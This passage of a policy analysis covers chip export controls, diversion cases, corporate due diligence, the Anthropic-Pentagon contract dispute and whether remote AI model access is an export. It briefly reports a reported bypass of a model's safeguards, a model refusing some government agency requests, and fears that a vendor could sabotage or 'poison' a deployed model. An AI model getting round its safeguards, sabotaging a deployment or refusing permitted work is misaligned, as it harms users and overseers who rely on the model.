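Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The rule still applies if a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into a larger product with little other US content. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several. Each provider may then check the customer properly without knowing how much computing the customer has rented elsewhere.

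The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS says they do not pose the same security threat. But they can run on the same chips as a language model, so an operator must know what its customer is using the chips for. Software distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy in tests Ansari cites, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Telling one kind of AI from another is probably harder. A control on computing power therefore depends partly on the customer's purpose, as the catch-all rules do.

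The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion to someone other than the approved recipient. The requirement applies even if no Chinese customer is involved. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

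### Bills that would go further

Four bills in Congress would extend the chip controls or write them into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend BIS's authority to remote and cloud access to controlled technology | Passed the House; the defence bill has a related licensing provision |
| Chip Security Act | Require safeguards against diversion and reports of suspected misuse | Passed a House committee in March; chip-tracking duties are in the defence bill |
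| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write limits on advanced chip exports into law and require checks on military and surveillance use | The defence bill would give Congress power over these exports |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment and stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries | A softened version is in the defence bill |

The annual defence bill is a good place for such measures because Congress nearly always passes one. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican published the bill's text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. They cite Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also require the Commerce Department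 to introduce licences for remote access to AI chips. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott has signalled support for the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The remote-access provision still matters because BIS's November rule relies on the agency's power over chips when they are sold, moved or put to a new use. A law that covered access itself would give BIS firmer authority over rentals from data centres that already have their chips.

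The Chip Security Act covers exported chips after delivery. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for these chips, which could be a check on a chip's location or a "periodic" audit of the site. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a data centre could move smuggled chips before an audit it expected. The objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could meet it by requiring inspections at short notice.

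A chip's location does not show what it is computing. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit, but Ansari found no working prototype. Estimates in that review are 18 months to four years for development, then another four years to get enough of the chips into use.

### Evidence of diversion

The largest known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Nvidia hardware to data centres in Southeast Asia. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They record US$13.3 billion in contracts for hardware whose sale to China the United States restricts (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). One entry is a US$1.52 billion order from a Singapore subsidiary of China's Alibaba for 440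 systems with Blackwell chips. Even if each system held only eight chips, the order would be roughly ten times the November rule's limit.

The documents are good evidence of a very large offshore market serving Chinese companies, much of which may have been legal when the parties signed the contracts. They are weaker evidence of smuggling, and they do not show any hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and the Alibaba subsidiary on 23 November 2026 over possible diversion. Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

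The case also shows that a supplier may achieve little by cutting off a customer on its own. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025, but Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Chips have also reached users in China whom the rules were meant to exclude. Baptista reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting access to them from Chinese suppliers. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). Its cybersecurity school had already rented two servers with eight H200s each for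 seven months to fine-tune models and train them by reinforcement learning.

These are small amounts of computing. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, the 16 rented chips would perform about 10²³ operations in seven months, a thousandth of 10²⁶. Their combined TPP is about 2 per cent of the November limit, so a foreign data centre could rent out the same amount without exceeding it. But the rent was only about 11 yuan, or 1.50 dollars, per chip per hour, so the controls evidently did not make a modest research project at a military-linked university expensive.

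The records cannot show how common such purchases are, because they cover only deals that public institutions disclosed, and a secret military laboratory would be unlikely to publish its contracts. They also contain little information about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were.

### Whether the controls have slowed AI

It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the best closed American models in the cyber tests of July 2026. A shortage of chips could explain that gap, but so could differences in data, staff or training methods.

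Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad for most of the period, so the gap of July 2026 does not show what controls would have achieved if they had also covered rentals. But companies would have had less reason to commit billions of dollars to data centres in Southeast Asia if they could have bought the same chips freely at home. The Megaspeed contracts suggest that the controls were a real obstacle, though companies could get round it by paying for computing power abroad.

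The American Action Forum concludes that controls can slow a rival but not stop it. It cites the capable models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built despite limited computing power, and the West's Cold War technology controls, which delayed Soviet-bloc countries but didn't keep the technology from them permanently. These examples support the conclusion but don't show whether the delay is a few months or several years.

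Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues for selling more chips to China. On this view, sales preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while a ban gives them a reason to develop their own. Huawei's share of world computing capacity was small but growing at the end of 2025. Supporters of controls can reply that China would want its own chips in any case, and that it would use the chips it bought in the meantime to train better models. Sales can both slow China's chip development and improve its models, so the choice depends partly on whether a government cares more about the next two years or the next ten.

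Evidence on military AI is thinner. Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts show that a military-linked university obtained computing power, but they do not show that any weapon improved as a result. Slower progress on frontier models also would not necessarily hold back the small models that guide drones.

### Finished models and ordinary hardware

Controls on training chips do little to stop people from running a model that already exists. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes if each were stored in four bits. The two servers Northwestern Polytechnical rented had sixteen H200s, with more than 2 terabytes of memory in total, so they could have held the whole model if connected.

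Facial recognition needs even less computing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras, and its system:

- examines five frames a second from each camera, using 10¹⁰ operations to find the faces in each frame;
- picks out one new face per camera every second, using 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations to turn it into a list of 512 numbers;
- compares that list with 10 million stored faces, which takes about another 10¹⁰ operations.

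Together, the three steps require about 8.5 × 10¹³ operations a second for the whole city, less than a tenth of the peak speed of one H100. Over a year, the system would perform about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. Training a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations, about 37,000 times as many.

Training the face-matching model takes even less computing power. If the developer trained it on 50 million photographs, 20 times each, and each pass over a photograph took 7.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, the total would be 7.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the frontier model's total. One server with eight H100s could finish the job within a day.

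The exact figures depend on the software and the number of passers-by, but even a system a hundred times as demanding would need only about ten H100s at peak speed, and the November rule allows 760. The surveillance checks in the AI OVERWATCH Act would have the same limitation because they apply to buyers of the most advanced chips, and a police force could run facial recognition on graphics cards made for video games.

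## The case for duties on companies beyond export licences

A police force can run facial recognition on ordinary hardware, using software that no control list covers, so neither chip controls nor licences do much to stop it. Domestic sales also need no export licence, whatever the buyer does with the product. For example, SIPRI cites press reports that the Israeli army's facial recognition system in Gaza uses software from Corsight AI, an Israeli company.

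SIPRI expects many transfers of facial recognition to stay outside export controls. In its paper for a project led by the campaign group Privacy International, it recommends also placing duties on companies, mainly human rights due diligence. This means finding out whether a company's business could harm people's rights and acting on the findings.

### What the guidelines ask of a seller

The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the source of most later texts. Under them, companies should "identify, prevent, mitigate and account for" their effects on human rights.

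Suppose a city police force in a country under no embargo orders crowd-scanning software from a European company. To identify the risks, the company would ask who will be on the watch list and whether the police there arrest people for protesting. To prevent harm, it could refuse the order or supply a version that searches only for a short list of people wanted for violent crimes. It could mitigate the remaining risk by keeping the right to inspect the search records and suspend the service. It would account for the sale by publishing what it had found and done. A licensing officer might ask some of the same questions, but only if the sale needed a licence, and mostly before delivery.

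The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises build on the UN principles and, according to SIPRI, cover the development, financing, sale, licensing and use of technology, as well as scientific research. They therefore apply to an AI developer that licenses a model and to a facial recognition company that sells through a reseller. Under the Guidelines, compliance with export controls is one safeguard among several, so a company that has checked the control lists still has to consider what its customer will do with the technology.

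The US State Department's 2019 guidance is more specific. It helps American companies apply the UN and OECD texts when they sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. It concentrates on products outside US export controls, such as the crowd-scanning package that an American company can sell to most foreign police forces without a licence. It names facial recognition and gait analysis among the risky technologies and lists red flags for sellers to resolve.

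In a 2024 report, the International Committee of the Red Cross explained how the law of war affects private companies, including those that sell to armies. It advises companies to consider that law when they develop and supply technology. This advice also covers civilian products that a warring party could misuse, such as surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software.

None of these four documents binds a company by itself, but some of the law behind them does. For example, a manager who knowingly helps an army commit a war crime can be prosecuted. Some governments have also turned parts of the guidelines into national law, as France did in 2017 and Germany in 2021.

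Arms manufacturers dispute how far the guidelines apply to them, arguing that their main duty is to apply for a licence and that the state that grants it is responsible for judging the human rights risks. Austria, Ireland and Mexico rejected this in a 2023 paper for members of the Arms Trade Treaty, saying that the UN principles apply whether or not a company has a licence. The manufacturers' argument is reasonable when officials have examined a sale closely and know things about the buyer that the company does not. It does not hold for unlisted software, because no official has examined the sale.

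### The EU due diligence directive and the AI Act

The European Union went furthest towards making due diligence compulsory. Its 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and parts of their supply chains. But after long debate, legislators left out the distribution, transport and storage of arms and listed dual-use products "once the export of the product is authorised".

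If the EU added facial recognition to its dual-use list, sellers would need export licences, but this exclusion would reduce their duties under the directive once they were licensed. The loss would be small in practice, because the directive's duties on the buyer's side of the chain cover only distribution, transport and storage on the company's behalf. They do not cover what a police force does with the software, whether or not the export was licensed.

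The directive also applies to fewer companies than originally planned. The EU postponed it in 2025. That December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed that it would apply from 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in annual turnover. A large cloud provider could meet that test, but most companies that specialise in facial recognition are far too small.

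AI safety law does not fill the gap either. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a system that a company also sells to hospitals or banks must still meet the Act's rules for those customers, but an army that uses it only for military purposes does not have to follow them.

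The Act has strict rules on facial recognition, but they protect people in the EU. It bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from identifying people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. This second ban covers police use in the EU and does not stop a European company from selling real-time identification systems to police elsewhere.

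*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), states that armies are fielding AI although no binding standards govern how anyone designs, tests or deploys it. This is true of standards written for AI, although the law of war still binds armies whatever weapons they use. That law does not specify how accurate a targeting model must be before a soldier relies on it. The paper argues that existing AI frameworks mostly offer broad principles, such as human oversight, without the measurements needed to check whether a system meets them.

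### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Because there is so little binding law, much depends on what companies choose to do. In August 2025 The Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired outside lawyers to investigate.

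On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft switched off specified storage and AI subscriptions. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and did not read the customer's data.

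Microsoft's decision to stop the service shows that a supplier can restrict the use of its technology where export law does not. Microsoft needed no court order or new control list, and it could cut off access because the service ran on its own computers. A company that had delivered a copy of its software could not have done the same.

Discovery in this case also depended heavily on luck. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Journalists with sources inside the unit and the company found what that review had missed. They might never have investigated a less newsworthy customer.

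The withdrawal was also narrow, since Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

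Anthropic tried to set limits on a customer, its own government, before the use it feared had taken place. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. The dispute is separate from the export order that the company received that June.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

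In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance.

The first reason is a warning about a product from the people who built and tested it, and it fits what is known about such models. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The second reason is a judgement that Congress has left the law out of date, and an AI company has no more authority on that question than anyone else.

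On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The Pentagon was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk within a week.

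Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit appeals court then upheld the Pentagon's other action 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
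| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Risk from Anthropic | Did not meet the definition | Ample support for the Pentagon's view |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for criticism | Lawful response to the refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Too little before the government acted | Prompt notice and a fair opportunity |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

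The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference. An American company that insists on its own terms is easier to describe as "any person" who might interfere with a system than as "an adversary".

The judges also interpreted the facts differently. In March a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that the company could not do either once the Pentagon had installed a model, and could not see what users asked it. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead supply a "poisoned" update. Lin thought the government's stated reasons were a pretext, partly because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

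The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In 2025, for example, Claude rejected some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. But the agency was using the commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The court was also concerned about a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, so the incident is better evidence of mistrust than of interference.

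Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a technology industry group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

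Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's records described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition was still pending when the article appeared on 20 November.

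Whoever wins, the dispute shows the weaknesses of contract terms as a safeguard. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. This helped the company in court, because without access it could hardly sabotage the system. But it also left the two limits dependent on the Pentagon's willingness to respect them. Microsoft, by contrast, could switch off an account on its own servers.

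The surveillance limit that Anthropic fought to keep also protected only Americans, so it would not have helped a person abroad whose messages an American agency collected. The UN principles make no such distinction, and a company that followed them would have to consider people in other countries too.

Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took effect, its revenue from defence contractors and related customers would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. Its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with it. A smaller company with one large military customer would find it much harder to refuse, and the army might lose little by replacing it.

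### Whether vendors should decide

Trump and Hegseth objected to the limits on principle. Trump said that decisions about how the armed forces fight belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders the president appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and said that only the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the forces' future. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a calmer version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses, commanders cannot be certain that the system will be available when they need it.

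There is a good democratic argument against letting AI companies set their own limits on how the military uses their products. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can vote out the head of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own limits, soldiers would also have to follow different rules for each program. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call it for permission to make an exception, but few commanders would want to do that in the middle of an operation.

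Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it offered to help move the work to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to buy from anyone it liked. The democratic argument supports that freedom, and it may support keeping Claude out of military systems altogether, as the appeals court allowed. It is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the armed forces.

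The phrase "all lawful uses" also restricts less than it seems to, because almost any use may be lawful where Congress has written no rule for AI in surveillance or targeting. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that Congress should write one. Until it does, either an official or a supplier has to decide what is safe enough, and the official at least answers to an elected government.

The argument from elections is much weaker for sales abroad. A police force that answers to a dictator has no democratic mandate to watch protesters. If the software is not on a control list, the seller's government has usually not decided whether to allow the sale, so the company is not overruling anyone when it refuses.

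Elected governments can also set the minimum standard for companies without adding items to the control lists. SIPRI recommends that they give public money for military research only to companies and institutes that have an export compliance programme and carry out human rights due diligence. It also suggests that companies have the staff who check control lists work with those who assess human rights risks. The funding condition would reach many start-ups that are too small to be covered by the EU directive, but it would not reach companies that don't need the money.

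## Whether remote access to a model counts as an export

A company needs an export licence only if it exports something. Shipping a machine abroad or emailing drawings to a foreign customer clearly counts. Remote access to a closed AI model is a harder case, because a lawyer in Toronto can use the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers in the United States and only its answers reach Canada.

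If remote access to a model counts as an export, a single list entry or notice from BIS can restrict something hundreds of millions of people do every day. Otherwise it covers only copies of the weights, which developers of closed models try never to hand over. In June 2026 the US government acted as though remote access was an export.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

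Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes its main demand, that Anthropic get a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to the lawyer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and the foreign engineers on Anthropic's own staff.

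Lutnick did not explain the decision. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes it to a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, though the company disputed the bypass's importance. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

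Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained under the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners should have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

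The withdrawal came with conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models before a broad release. These conditions govern how a company develops and releases its products, and they would make just as much sense for a model with no foreign users.

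That same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, with a similar result.

### The powers that Lutnick cited

The letter was an "is informed" notice. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had sent such notices fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. It had never used one to control access to an AI model. A notice takes effect at once, without public comment, which makes it useful in an emergency. But it can only add a licence requirement to something that is already an export, re-export or transfer.

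Lutnick relied partly on rule 744.22, which concerns military-intelligence customers in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using the rule to require licences for every foreign person in every country.

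The government could answer that the rule covers diversion as well as direct sales. A Chinese intelligence officer can work through a front company in Dubai or a borrowed account in London, and a list of countries will not keep that officer out if Anthropic cannot tell who its users are. Lutnick seems to have had this in mind when he based the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, in the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

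Diversion explains why an order might extend beyond the named countries. It is a poor reason for including Anthropic's foreign employees, whose identities the company already knew, and Lutnick exempted them before ordinary users regained any access. The diversion argument also needs evidence that the named intelligence services were likely to get access. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, the government relations strategist Joseph Hoefer (2026) mentions one possible source of concern, a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He writes that this worried officials because an adversary might copy the model's abilities. The report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody in government had raised the matter with it.

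Lutnick's other authority was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This power suits a worldwide order better because it is not tied to a list of countries, but the Act requires interagency review and public notice before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had completed those steps, whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had tested those models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

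Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that no interagency review took place and that the law did not require one, because "is informed" letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). This reasonably describes an ordinary notice under rule 744.22, but it does not answer the House members' question about the separate procedure for emerging technologies. If the department skipped that procedure, the order has to rest on rule 744.22 alone, and its worldwide scope becomes much harder to defend.

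### Whether an answer releases the model

Both powers are useless against ordinary customers unless those customers receive an export. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the transfers that the letter covered:

- taking the model out of the United States;
- moving it from one foreign country to another;
- transferring it within a foreign country;
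- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export.

When a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model itself is not sent to Canada. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that users abroad gain access to a capability without gaining possession of the technology. The government therefore has to show that providing access counts as sending or releasing the model.

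Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that remote access to the model is not an export. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, as it said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and cloud companies had relied on them for years. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, architecture or source code, just as a customer who buys gas cylinders does not learn how to build the machine that winds them.

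Some of Anthropic's foreign employees work directly with the weights, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. A French engineer at Anthropic who handles them may therefore receive a deemed export, while the French student in Boston who only types questions probably does not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

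Even for the weights, the government would have to say what kind of item they are, because the deemed export rule excludes object code. BIS treated weights as technology in its January 2025 list entry. But the regulations define technology as information required for developing, producing or using another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name that item. The definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly did not refer to AI.

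Supporters of the order can cite Rozenshtein, who called its legal basis "plausible" three days after it was issued, before Bloomberg published the letter. But Rozenshtein distinguished between controlling the model's weights, its dangerous answers and all access to the running model, and thought it "far from clear" that access alone was an export. To justify banning all foreign access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, so only a complete ban would prevent those answers from being exported.

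Distillation is a more direct argument for treating remote access as an export, because a competitor that trains its own model on Fable 5's answers gains some of the ability it would have gained from a copy of the weights. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese developers doing this, so it could hardly deny the danger.

The Harvard essay responds by comparing model access to object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct something close to the original source code from object code, with much labour, yet giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export. By the same reasoning, access to a model should not count as a release just because the model could be distilled. This is a good argument for the student in Boston, but it helps the lawyer in Toronto less, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, Anthropic would have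 to rely on the simpler argument that it sent them no program.

Distillation also takes far more queries than ordinary users send, so the danger would more easily justify limits on bulk use, or a notice about accounts that show this pattern, than a ban on everyone who is not American.

The essay suggests another defence for Anthropic, that the EAR exclude published software. The government's theory that using Fable 5 releases its technology strengthens this defence, which would otherwise look weak for a closed model because Anthropic keeps the program to itself and gives the public only access. If the theory is right, Anthropic had already released the technology to a very large public. The government would then have to explain why this was not publication, perhaps by pointing to terms of service that restrict what users do with the answers.

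### What Congress and BIS had said before

Many lawmakers assumed before June that existing law did not cover remote access. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS authority over it (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill's House sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). The senators who introduced a companion bill described the same gap (Office of Sen. Dave McCormick, 2025). The sponsors of both bills wanted tighter controls, so they had no reason to understate the government's powers.

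The sponsors' statements are only indirect evidence, because a court interpreting the 2018 Act would give limited weight to what later members of Congress thought it meant, especially in a bill that has not become law. The sponsors were also thinking mainly of Chinese companies renting American chips, and they said little about people using a finished model.

By then, BIS had moved some way from its older opinions. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* cites 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that giving access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence under the catch-all rules. The warning covered access that might help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programmes in China and other listed countries. The June letter was much broader, because it required a licence whatever the user's country or purpose.

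BIS's US-person rule suits online services better than its controls on exports alone, because the rule covers services as well. BIS could use it against dangerous users, but could not use it to cut off an ordinary user, such as a lawyer in Toronto.

### Single answers as controlled technical data

Some lawyers would apply the controls to the content of each answer rather than to the model. Mayer Brown suggests that in June BIS may have meant to control only the models' offensive outputs, without claiming authority over AI models in general.

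The legal basis for treating some model outputs as exports is fairly strong. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the definitions of technology in the EAR, and of technical data in the State Department's ITAR, depend on what information does and not on who or what produced it. Suppose an engineer in China runs a production line with methods A, B and C from BIS's own example, gets a product that reaches 399 MHz, just below the controlled level of 400 MHz, and asks an American model how to improve it. If the model explains principles found in any textbook, the answer is published information and needs no licence. If it works out methods D and E, which nobody has published, the answer contains the information required to reach the controlled level, and an American consultant who emailed the same advice would be exporting technology.

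This theory avoids the dispute over release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It also describes something models can already do. The Law Reform Institute worked with an ITAR specialist to test publicly available models from four leading US developers. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category of weapon or military equipment. The institute did not test the answers by building anything from them, and it kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the results were. Wrong answers may be less dangerous, but a company would not want to rely on their being wrong as a defence.

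Just Security treats the developer as the exporter because the developer decides who can use a closed model and what safeguards it has. Civil penalties under export control laws do not require proof of intent, so a developer could be liable for an answer that it never saw and had tried to prevent.

Developers cannot easily comply. A specialist may need hours to decide whether one document contains controlled information. The rules also depend on the reader's nationality and location. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export to a South African in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. Users can lie about who and where they are. Compliance would also require checking whether the information had already been published. If a model assembles an answer from a dozen public sources that nobody had put together, the published-information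 exclusion might not apply. Giving an answer through a public chatbot does not publish it, because only one person receives it.

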